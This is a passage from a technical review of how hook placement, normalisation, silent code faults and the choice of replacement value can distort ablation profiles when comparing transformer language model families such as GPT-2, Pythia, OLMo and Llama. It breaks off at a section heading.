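# Confounds in ablation-based comparisons across model families

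## What an ablation profile is and how it is used to compare models

Ablation is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher replaces the activation of one component (the numbers the component computes for a given input) with a value that lacks its normal information, runs the network on a set of inputs, and measures how much performance drops. The component can be as small as one direction in activation space or as large as a whole layer. Repeating this for every component of one kind gives a list of performance drops, called the effect profile, which researchers usually plot against depth in the network.

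Researchers compare ablation profiles to infer whether language models work alike, but confounds and artefacts can mislead them. A confound is a second factor that varies along with the one under study and could explain the result. An artefact is a feature of the result that comes from the measuring procedure rather than the model. The models compared usually belong to different families, which are sets of models that share an architecture and a training recipe, such as Pythia, OLMo or Gemma. Families differ in many respects at once, and some of these affect what the intervention removes or how much damage the metric can show. Such differences could explain why one model loses most of its performance at a single layer while another loses a little at every layer, even if the first architecture does not concentrate a function that the second spreads out. They could also give two curves the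 same shape even if the models work differently.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models in these comparisons are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary) from the tokens before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a series of additions. The model first turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), so at one position

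$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{\text{in}} + \sum_h \text{head}_h, \qquad x^{\text{out}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads carry information between positions. Each head takes an average over the current and earlier tokens, weighted by their content, and turns it into an update. The MLP works on each position separately. GPT-2 runs attention first and then the MLP, whereas Pythia models run both in parallel on the same input, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). Removing the attention sublayer of layer 5 therefore changes the input to that layer's MLP in GPT-2 but not in Pythia.

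Attention code does not usually compute the sum over heads as written above. It stacks the heads' results $r_1, \dots, r_H$ into one long vector and multiplies that by a single matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that the two descriptions are equivalent, by cutting $W_O$ into one block per head:

$$W_O\,[r_1; \dots; r_H] = W_O^{1} r_1 + \dots + W_O^{H} r_H$$

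Each head therefore adds its own contribution to the output. The heads occupy separate slices of numbers only before the multiplication, after which every output channel can mix contributions from all heads.

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. Early transformers applied it to the output of each block, later ones apply it to the input, and models such as Llama 2 use a variant that does not subtract the mean. Because the scaling factor depends on the whole residual stream, deleting one component also changes the scale at which later layers receive everything else. At the end, the model normalises the final vector $h_L$, multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$.

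### Ablation effects and a small example

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the ablated model as the same model with one component's value set to something else and all other parts held fixed. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. For a metric $M$ on which higher is better, averaged over the same inputs both times, the ablation effect of component $c$ is

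$$\text{effect}(c) = M(\text{intact}) - M(c\ \text{ablated})$$

A positive effect is damage, and a negative one means that the model did better without the component. (Li and Janson subtract in the opposite order, because their metric is a loss.)

Suppose a researcher gives two six-layer models prompts such as "When Anna and Paul reached the station, Anna gave a ticket to", where the right continuation is "Paul". The metric is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Both intact models average 4.0. With invented numbers, ablating one layer at a time gives:

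| Ablated layer | Model A, score | Model A, effect | Model B, score | Model B, effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Model A has a peaked profile and model B a flat one. Whether a profile counts as flat depends on how large a difference the researcher treats as negligible. B's effects span 0.2, so its profile is flat if the limit is 0.3 but not if it is 0.1.

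The height of a profile matters as well as its shape. If every effect in model B had been about 0.0, the profile would be just as flat, but it would mean instead that no single layer was needed or that the procedure failed to detect that one was. Kousar and Zia (2026) report such a case in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, for image models that combine attention with state-space layers, a recurrent alternative to attention. Ablating one block reduced accuracy by an average of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, depending on model size, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 points in two attention-only models.

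Profiles of single heads work the same way but are longer. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task, using the log-probability of the right word as the metric. The profile for this one small model was peaked. The five heads with the largest effects averaged 0.412 on prompts not used to choose them, compared with 0.029 for five heads drawn at random.

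A peak shows where the metric depends on the component, which is not necessarily where information is easiest to find. *Refit the Probe*, a 2026 preprint, compares the two using ablations of a single direction at each layer and probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a variable from the activations. It reports that the best probe and the largest ablation response were at different layers in every pretrained model it covers.

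### Where the method came from

The term "lesion" comes from neurology, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. In machine learning, Veit and colleagues (2016) deleted layers from ResNets, image networks with residual connections, and found that the networks mostly kept working. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the experiment in transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

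Head pruning aimed to make models smaller and faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's term in the sum by 0 or 1, which let them turn heads off one at a time. In the encoder of a translation model, only 8 of 96 heads changed translation quality significantly when removed, and half of those 8 removals improved it. They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because heads that are redundant individually cannot all be removed together. When they removed heads cumulatively, the translation model withstood the loss of about 20% of its heads, and BERT, a text-classification model, about 40%, before performance fell sharply.

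Circuit analysis, which Elhage and colleagues helped to start, has a more ambitious aim, which is to identify which heads and MLPs together carry out a given computation, and how. Ablation became its standard test of whether a proposed part matters, so ablation results began to bear on claims about mechanism.

### Two inferences

Lad and colleagues make both inferences in one paper, as hypotheses. They deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Deleting the first layer severely damaged every model's performance, while deleting a middle layer did little damage. They interpreted the flat middle of the curves as a sign of ensembling, in which many shallow sub-networks contribute to the output, so losing one matters little. They also proposed four "universal" stages of inference, based on the similarity of the curves across models and on other measurements.

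A flat ablation curve can be read as a sign that a function is distributed across many heads. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares curves for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models as heads are removed one after another, and it gives redundant heads and "more distributed pathways" as a reason to expect a gentler decline in larger models. Counts of important heads can be read in the same way. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the heads behind induction, the continuation of a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text, and a sweep over selection thresholds settled on two heads in OLMo 1B and six to eleven in Pythia 1B. These counts are weak evidence that induction is more distributed in Pythia, because the intact OLMo and Pythia models scored only 1.00% and 4.05% in that sweep, which left very little performance for an ablation to remove,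 especially in OLMo.

"Distributed" can also mean either that each component does a small part of the work or that several components can each do all of it. Removing one component does little damage in both cases, so only removing a group can distinguish them. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type from MambaVision at once, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block alone, which fits the second meaning much better than the first.

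*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) reports one layerwise pattern "across every model and domain" for prompts with three elements drawn from cyclic concepts. Removing the part of the activation that depends jointly on the first two elements always hurt accuracy at an earlier depth than removing the part that depends on all three. This similarity is real, but it is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks, because any model that combines the elements step by step would plausibly show the same order, whichever heads and MLPs it used.

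### Rival explanations of a flat profile

A flat profile fits the claim that a function is distributed. It also fits several less interesting stories:

- The intervention removed nothing, because the code never changed the activation that later layers received.
- It removed the wrong thing, for example a slice of the mixed output of all heads in place of one head.
- The metric had no room to fall, because the intact model was already at the bottom of the scale, or so sure of its answers that a loss of confidence changed none of them.
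- Noise from a small sample of prompts hid real differences between components.
- Averaging erased the differences, because different components matter for different prompts.
- Other components compensated for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.
- The model really is uniform.

GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no head ablation could lower its accuracy. A profile based on that score could not show damage from any ablation, even if some heads strongly affected the model's confidence in the right answer.

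Several of these causes can also affect only one of the compared models, which makes the artefact look like a difference in architecture. Lad and colleagues raise a related problem in their own data, where GPT-2 was more robust to layer deletion than Pythia. They suspect this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random units and probably encourages redundancy, and because its layers have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

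### Rival explanations of two similar profiles

- The same fault flattened both profiles, and two failed measurements agree with each other.
- Both models are fragile at the same depths to any disturbance, whatever information it removes.
- One very large effect, often at the first layer, accounts for most of the agreement.
- The metric reached its floor in both models, so both curves stop at the same height.
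- Rescaling each curve to its own maximum removed a difference in size.
- Averaging over heads, prompts or training runs hid the fact that different components do the work.
- Different mechanisms produce the same damage.
- The models share training data or an ancestor, so the likeness says little about architecture.
- The mechanism really is shared.

Models that perform different tasks can be fragile at the same depth. The first layer was crucial in GPT-2, in Pythia and in the ResNets of Veit and colleagues. Lad and colleagues explain this for language models by treating the first layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the network receives input unlike anything it received in training. Two profiles that both peak at layer 1 may therefore agree for a reason unrelated to the task. One way to check is to use matched controls, which are perturbations of equal size that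 lack the property under test.

*Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026) provides evidence that damaging different components can have the same effect. It describes damaging language-model layers to reproduce the naming errors of people with aphasia, a language disorder. Damaging a random layer instead of the one chosen for each case still reproduced most cases faithfully. The errors could narrow down the damaged layer only to a group of functionally equivalent layers.

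### What rests on the comparison

Researchers do much of this work on small open models, and the results are more useful if they hold for other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. Components might correspond in function, position, when they appear in training, relations to other components, or the region of weight space they occupy. Agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the rest. Across four Pythia sizes, with nine random seeds each, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions varied considerably more. In Xu's experiment with a 51-million-parameter model, six training runs that differed only in their random seed all learned to retrieve a code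 word from the text, but each used different heads, so a head-by-head comparison would not show that the runs share this function.

The same caution applies to similarities between models' weights. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) uses one structural criterion to select a single row of weights in a feed-forward layer in each of 22 text and genomic models, then ablates that row. Ablating it usually had a larger effect than ablating random rows from the same layer, but the difference was close to zero in most models and very large in a few.

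Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated previous-token heads on the name-completion task from the example above. Accuracy fell by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B and rose by 6 in OLMo 1B, which belongs to a different model family. Someone who had studied only Pythia and wanted to prune or monitor the heads behind this behaviour in OLMo would have started with the wrong ones. The paper is a preprint covering three models. Pythia and OLMo also differ in both training data and architecture, so the result shows that the Pythia finding did not carry over to OLMo, but not which difference was responsible.

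## Checking that the intervention removes the intended component in each model

Xu's contrast between Pythia and OLMo is informative only if the ablation removed the same kind of component from both models. A script can run without errors and still remove the wrong thing. Researchers usually ablate with a hook, a function that reads or overwrites an activation during the forward pass (the computation from input to output). If the hook is in slightly the wrong place, the experiment still produces a number for every head and layer, and the resulting curve may look normal.

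### A slice of channels that is not a head

Huang found such a hook while auditing existing head-ablation code, and measured how far it distorts the profile of GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common English words and repeats the first three, for example "river table cloud lemon. river table cloud", and the right continuation is "lemon". Huang drew the words at random, so the model can find the answer only by looking back at the first list. Before computing any effect, Huang split 200 prompts into 100 discovery prompts for ranking the heads and 100 held-out prompts for measuring the top-ranked heads. Huang scored log-probability rather than accuracy because GPT-2 small copies so well that a loss of confidence would rarely change its answer.

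To remove head 0 from a layer of GPT-2 small, a hook has to zero the head's 64 outputs before the output projection. Each layer has 12 heads, whose outputs are joined into a vector of 768 numbers, and the projection turns this into another vector of 768 numbers. Because the two vectors have the same length, a hook placed after the projection can zero channels 0 to 63 without raising an error, and the result can be mislabeled as an ablation of head 0. But the projection has already mixed the heads, so this hook removes 64 of the 768 channels from every head's contribution and leaves head 0's contribution intact in the other 704.

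Huang ran the correct and faulty hooks on the discovery prompts. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Two unrelated rankings would share none of their top five about 84% of the time, so there was no evidence that the faulty hook found important heads better than chance. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the correct hook's ranking barely changed between the discovery and held-out prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974).

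The result was the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, where the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap. Both models belong to one family, so these results don't establish how large the discrepancy would be in Llama or OLMo. But the cause is algebraic and applies to any model whose output projection mixes the heads. If a researcher used the faulty hook on one family and the correct hook on another, the profiles could differ for this reason alone. Using the faulty hook on both might make heads within a layer look more alike than they are, because every slice contains a contribution from each head.

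The same placement appears in a recent description of patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run. According to an appendix of *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), per-head patches, where used, split the projection's output into head-sized blocks. Those blocks are not heads either. Patching a whole attention block avoids this problem because it doesn't require separating the heads.

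### What output normalisation does to an ablation

Many families, including Llama and Qwen, normalise the input of each sublayer and add its raw output to the residual stream. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 instead normalise the output before adding it, and Gemma 2 normalises both. The norm in these families is RMSNorm, which divides a vector $u$ of $d$ numbers by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each channel by a learned gain $\gamma$:

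$$\text{RMSNorm}(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u}{\text{rms}(u)}, \qquad \text{rms}(u) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i u_i^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Ignoring it, multiplying $u$ by any $a > 0$ multiplies $\text{rms}(u)$ by $a$ as well, so the factor cancels:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(au) = \gamma \odot \frac{au}{a\,\text{rms}(u)} = \text{RMSNorm}(u)$$

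Shrinking the attention output to half or even 5% of its size before this norm therefore has no effect. Setting it to exactly zero removes it, because the norm maps a zero vector to zero. If a researcher shrinks an attention output in steps, the damage can grow gradually in Llama, but in OLMo 3 it would stay at zero until the last step and then jump. That jump could be mistaken for a threshold in how OLMo 3 uses attention.

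Removing one head has a less obvious side effect. Let $u$ be the sum of the contributions of $H$ heads, and suppose these are orthogonal (at right angles to one another) and all of length $c$. Then $u$ has length $c\sqrt{H}$ before the ablation and $c\sqrt{H-1}$ after it. The norm scales both to the same size, so it enlarges the remaining heads by

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{H-1}}, \quad \text{which for } H = 8 \text{ is } \sqrt{8/7} \approx 1.07$$

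A 7% increase in the other seven heads is probably harmless, but the distortion is larger when one head dominates. Removing an orthogonal head that accounts for a share $f$ of the squared length of $u$ scales the others up by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-f}$, which is 1.41 for a head with half of the total and 3.16 for a head with nine tenths. The measurement is therefore most distorted for the strongest heads, which are often the ones a profile is meant to find. Real heads are not orthogonal, and if a head partly cancels the others, removing it lengthens the sum, so normalization shrinks the rest.

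There are two reasonable ways to ablate a head in a model like OLMo, which normalizes the sum of the head outputs before adding it to the residual stream. Zeroing the head's output before the norm gives what the model would compute if that head produced nothing, including the rescaling of the other heads' contributions. Subtracting $\gamma \odot u_h / \text{rms}(u)$ after the norm, where $u_h$ is the head's contribution and $\text{rms}(u)$ comes from the intact run, removes only the head's own term. In Llama the two methods give the same result, because nothing rescales the sum before it enters the residual stream. A comparison between OLMo and Llama can report both results for OLMo. If OLMo looks more distributed than Llama under only one method, that difference depends on the rescaling.

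*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports an error caused by leaving the norm out of an analysis of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The analysis was meant to find which heads write to the "refusal direction", the direction along which activations differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. It added up the contributions of the embedding, every head and every MLP, then divided the total by what the network had actually written in that direction. The ratio should have been 1 but was 3.05. An automatic check missed the error because it only required a ratio of at least 0.90. Multiplying each contribution by its own sublayer's factor $\gamma/\text{rms}(u)$ brought the ratio to 0.9999, and Reblitz-Richardson now accepts only values between 0.90 and 1.10.

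The missing factor differs between sublayers, so correcting for it raised the MLPs' share of the total from 0.23 to 0.384. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, applies the same sum to Llama 3.1, which does not normalise outputs, and gets 1.0008 with no correction. Running the uncorrected calculation on both models would therefore give accurate contributions for Llama and distorted ones for OLMo.

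This mistake affects attribution, which calculates contributions from stored activations. An ablation that runs the model applies the real norm, and Reblitz-Richardson's patching results were the same with or without the correction. But researchers often use attribution to choose which heads to ablate, so the error can still affect an ablation study. The threefold figure comes from one model and one research programme.

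### Other architectural features that change what a hook means

The table lists hook points that remove roughly the same thing in different families.

| Feature | Example | What differs | Comparable place to ablate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output normalisation | Gemma 2, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 | The norm rescales whatever the ablation leaves | A head's term, both before and after the norm |
| Grouped-query attention | Llama 3.1 | Several heads share keys and values | Each head's result just before the output projection |
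| Attention and MLP in parallel | Pythia | A layer's MLP does not receive that layer's attention output | The whole layer, or attention alone with the same layer's MLP output frozen |
| State-space or linear-attention layers | MambaVision | No attention weights, and sometimes no heads | The output of the whole sublayer that moves information between tokens |
| Mixture of experts | Mixtral, GPT-OSS | Each token passes through only a few of the MLPs | The combined output of all experts in the layer |

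An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier tokens to decide how much weight each token gets, then averages their "values" using those weights. In GPT-2, every head has its own keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention, with 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each set serves four heads. Zeroing one set of values therefore removes one head's content in GPT-2 but four heads' content in Llama, which could make Llama's heads look more important than they are. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each query head's result just before the output projection, where Huang's correct hook also acts. The software it uses, TransformerLens, makes a separate copy of the shared weights for each query head. Four heads share those weights in the original model, so an edit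 to one copy has no exact counterpart there.

**Parallel sublayers.** Lad and colleagues ablated attention and MLP sublayers separately as well as whole layers. GPT-2 runs the two sublayers in sequence and Pythia runs them in parallel, so ablating attention changes the input to the same layer's MLP in GPT-2 but not in Pythia. Two models that rely equally on attention could therefore differ in how much the ablation damages them. Researchers can make the results comparable by recording the MLP's output in an intact run of GPT-2 and holding it at that value during the attention ablation. Deleting whole layers also avoids the problem, but cannot separate the effects of attention from those of the MLP.

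**State-space and linear-attention layers.** These layers carry information forward in a state that they update at every token. They do not compute a softmax weight for each pair of tokens, so an experiment that zeroes the attention from one token to another has no direct equivalent. The hybrid model in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) has attention matrices in only six layers, every fourth one from layer 3 to layer 23. A profile of its attention heads therefore has gaps at the other depths, and plotting those gaps as zeros would make attention look concentrated. Where a recurrent layer does have heads, an output projection usually mixes them too, so Huang's warning about slices also applies.

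In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. If a layer has 64 experts, each token uses 8, and the router spreads tokens evenly, then each expert handles one token in eight. An ablation with an average effect of 0.8 on those tokens has an average effect of only about 0.1 over all tokens, ignoring indirect effects. A profile over experts would therefore be lower than a profile over ordinary MLPs, even if each expert mattered greatly to the tokens it handles. The result also depends on how the expert is removed. Zeroing an expert's output removes its term from the sum, whereas removing the expert from the router's options sends the token to a different expert, which may do part of the same job.

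Uniform naming helps with these differences but does not remove them. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names, so that one script can run on many families. But its name for the attention output refers to whatever the attention module returns, which in Gemma 2 has not yet passed through the output norm. The original names can be more misleading. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual source of these models' code, `post_attention_layernorm` is a norm on the attention output in OLMo 2 and a norm on the MLP's input in Llama. A hook that selects modules by this name would run on both families but intervene in different places. Reblitz-Richardson's code instead looks for a module called `post_feedforward_layernorm` to decide whether a model normalises its outputs.

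### Interventions that silently do nothing

If an intervention never reaches the later layers, every effect is zero. A working ablation almost never has an effect of exactly zero on a continuous metric such as log-probability, so a row of zeros usually means the code has a fault. Rounding differences between runs can turn the zeros into very small numbers, which makes the fault harder to recognise.

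One common cause is a hook that discards its own work. Most of these models run in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook runs after the module has computed its output, and a value that the hook returns replaces that output. The following hook makes a copy, zeroes part of the copy, and returns nothing:

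```python
def broken_hook(module, inputs, output):
    ablated = output.clone()
    ablated[..., 0:64] = 0
    # no return statement, so the model keeps the original output
```

According to an older version of the PyTorch documentation, a forward hook can change a module's input, but this has no effect on the module's computation, which has already finished. To alter the input that the module uses, the researcher needs a pre-hook, which runs before the module does.

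Library updates can break a hook that used to work. Dumas reports that from version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers began to return a plain activation tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing it, and that this caused silent bugs in many experiments. Older code uses `output[0]` to take the activations out of the tuple, but on a plain tensor the same expression selects the first prompt in the batch. A hook meant to zero the last token of every prompt with `output[0][:, -1]` would instead zero the last channel at every token of the first prompt. The profile would probably be low and flat but not exactly zero, and the bug would affect only the families with the new format.

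A hook may also never run, for example because it is attached to a module that the model does not call. The training code in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses hooks to delete a set of directions during fine-tuning. It counts how often the hooks fire and rejects any run in which the count is zero. This check is easy to add, but it would not catch the broken hook above, which fires every time.

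Fused attention code causes a related failure. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic "eager" attention builds the full matrix of attention weights in memory, while optimised versions rearrange the calculation to avoid the resulting memory traffic. FlashAttention-2, for instance, works through the matrix in small blocks. The default is SDPA, an optimised PyTorch function, and the attention function need not return any weights, so a researcher who wants to zero a head's weights may have nothing to edit. Switching to eager attention makes the weights available, but the researcher has to edit them before they multiply the values. Edits made after the attention function returns have no effect because the function has already used the weights.

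Writing a custom attention function can solve this but introduce a new fault. Hugging Face warns that unless the researcher also registers a matching mask function, the library passes no mask to the attention layers. The mask stops each token from attending to later tokens, so a custom function that doesn't enforce this rule itself will let tokens attend to later ones without raising an error. If the researcher uses the standard code for the intact model and the custom function for every ablated one, each measured effect combines the damage from the ablation with the damage from losing the mask. The resulting profile could be high and nearly flat, which is much easier to mistake for a real finding than a row of zeros.

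### Tests to run on each model

Each of these faults can affect one model family but not another, so code that passes a test on GPT-2 may still fail on OLMo. Five tests can detect most of these faults, and all of them can run on a few prompts.

The researcher runs the experimental code without an ablation and compares its logits with those of the standard model, which should match. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which rewrites a model's attention function to allow interventions, reports a largest difference of 0.00006 on 48 items, with the same top answer on all of them. This comparison would reveal a missing attention mask. It is also useful for tools such as TransformerLens that reimplement models from scratch, because Dumas notes that these versions can differ slightly from the originals. *Deneb-Vritra* also replaces a layer's activations with identical copies and finds a difference of exactly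 0.0. This shows that the replacement step adds no error of its own, but a hook that never runs would give the same result.

The comparison should extend to the scoring code. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found that their test program did not stop OLMo-3 at its end-of-turn token. This added a stray word to its replies, turning "d1" into "d1user", and the program misread them. The unmodified model therefore looked worse than it was, which made every modified version look better by comparison. In an ablation study, a fault like this would hide some of the damage, but only in the affected model family. Zavattari and colleagues caught it by checking that the unmodified model behaved the same way in the evaluation as it had during data collection.

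Huang's code tests whether the hook changes only the requested head by comparing the input of the output projection with and without the hook. The head's 64 numbers must be zero, and every other number must be the same as before. The faulty hook fails because it leaves the projection's input unchanged, even though it changes the logits. The same comparison can extend across layers. In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, adding a vector to the activations at layer 12 left the attention patterns at layers 3, 7 and 11 identical and changed those at layers 15, 19 and 23, as expected, because information flows only forwards through the layers. After an attention ablation, the same layer's MLP output should change in GPT-2, where the sublayers run in sequence, and stay identical in Pythia, where they run in parallel.

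The contributions of all heads in a layer, plus any constant term, should add up to what that attention sublayer adds to the residual stream. This check gave 3.05 in OLMo 3. Some software has it built in. For example, the attribution step of the framework described in *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap between the sum of the estimated contributions and the quantity they should explain. Reblitz-Richardson's ratio covers a single direction, so it would miss errors in other directions and errors that cancel. Comparing the two full vectors is stricter and takes almost no extra computation. The sum cannot detect Huang's faulty hook, because slices of the output add up to the whole output just as heads do.

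PyTorch returns a handle for each hook, and calling `handle.remove()` detaches the hook. The model should then produce exactly its original output, which Huang's tests also confirm. If a loop over layers omits this step, it ablates layer 1, then layers 1 and 2 together, then layers 1 to 3, and so on. The measured damage therefore tends to rise with depth until the metric can fall no further. Two model families run through the same loop would both show this pattern, and a reader could mistake it for a shared mechanism.

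When a new model gives a flat profile, the researcher needs to know that the same code could have produced a peak. One way to check is to run an ablation that should damage the model. Nnterp's automatic checks include a basic version of this test, confirming that interventions affect the model's output. Deleting the first layer is a stronger test, since it badly damaged every GPT-2 and Pythia model that Lad and colleagues tried, but it does not test the code that selects a head.

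Theory predicts the result of applying the head hook to every head in every layer. With all attention removed, no information can pass between tokens, so the model's prediction depends only on the last token and its position. The researcher can pair each Anna and Paul prompt with a copy of the same length in which the names are swapped. Both prompts end in the same token, so the model must give each name the same score in both. Each name is the right answer once, so the logit difference averages zero over the pair. In a hybrid model, the researcher also has to ablate the recurrent layers. An average well away from zero means that some of the hooks are not working. This test cannot replace the check on the target slice, because Huang's faulty hook would pass it. Zeroing all twelve slices removes the whole attention output, even if no single slice corresponds to a head.

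## Choosing what replaces the removed activation, and at which tokens

Even when a hook reaches the right component, the experimenter must choose what value to write there and at which tokens. The simplest value is zero, but zero may be an ordinary output for a component in one model family and an extreme one in another, so the same script can disturb the two models by very different amounts.

### Five replacements

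Let $A(x)$ be the component's activation on input $x$. Li and Janson use "total ablation" for any method that replaces $A(x)$ with a value that carries no information about $x$. Four of the five methods below are total ablations. The fifth, counterfactual ablation, deliberately keeps part of the information.

| Method | New value | What it removes | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | $0$ | All information about the input, plus any constant part of the output | Nothing, but later layers may never have received a zero here |
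| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X)]$ | All variation between inputs | An average that may resemble no real output |
| Resample | $A(X')$, with $X'$ drawn independently of $x$ | All information about this input | Information about a different input |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi$ edits the input | Only what the edit changes | The edited version of the same information |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage | All information about the input | As little misleading information as a constant can |

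The methods can give different results for the same component because they remove different information. For the prompt in which Anna gives a ticket to Paul, a counterfactual version changes both names and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. A head that only tracks grammar produces almost the same output for both versions, so counterfactual ablation shows little effect. Zeroing that head could still do a lot of damage, because the model's prediction also depends on grammar.

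The optimal constant has no simple formula. If $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are, then

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Li and Janson search for the replacement constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For an attention head, they adjust the constant before the output projection, so it can add to the residual stream only what the head itself could.

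### The case for the least damaging constant

Replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance by removing information the model needs, which Li and Janson call deletion. The new value can also mislead later layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting information from other components. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing, and they want to measure deletion without it.

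Their example is a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier lost that information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one and the loss is infinite, even though the component held the same information in both cases.

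The argument for optimal ablation follows from this. Every total ablation deletes everything the component conveyed about the input, so if one method does more damage than another, deletion cannot explain the difference. The smallest damage is therefore the best available estimate of deletion. No total ablation can do less damage than the optimal constant. Write $g(a)$ for the expected loss with the component fixed at $a$. A method that draws its value $R$ at random, independently of the input, has an expected loss of

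$$\mathbb{E}[g(R)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value it averages.

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using name-completion prompts. They measured damage as the KL divergence (a distance between probability distributions) from the intact model's predictions.

| Method | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
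| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Zero ablation did about 17 times as much damage on average as the optimal constant, so the heights of two models' profiles are hardly comparable unless both models were ablated with the same method. The last column, which matters more for the shape of a profile, shows how closely each method's results match those of counterfactual ablation on which components matter most. Zero ablation matches much less closely than the other methods.

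For the median component, counterfactual ablation did almost the same damage as optimal ablation, but its average damage was more than eight times as high. A few components must account for most of that gap. These are plausibly the ones that carry the names, since giving the model a wrong name is a clear case of spoofing.

The optimal constant carries no information about the individual input, but it can carry information about the task. If the right answer to 90% of a set of questions is "yes", a constant that pushes the model towards "yes" will make a component that distinguishes yes from no look nearly useless. Li and Janson also concede that the constant may bring out mechanisms that the intact model does not use, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks. In a comparison between families, the search may work less well in one model than in the other, which would overstate the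 damage to that model. As a partial check, the optimal constant should never do more damage than the mean on the inputs used for the search, because the search starts at the mean.

The effect of zero ablation also depends on how a model was trained. Li and Janson note that a network trained with dropout learns to treat a zero as a sign that a component carries no information, so zero ablation involves less spoofing in such a network. This may help explain why GPT-2 withstood layer deletion better than Pythia, in addition to the redundancy that Lad and colleagues suspect. The protection is probably partial, since ordinary dropout does not remove whole layers.

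### How large a change each replacement makes

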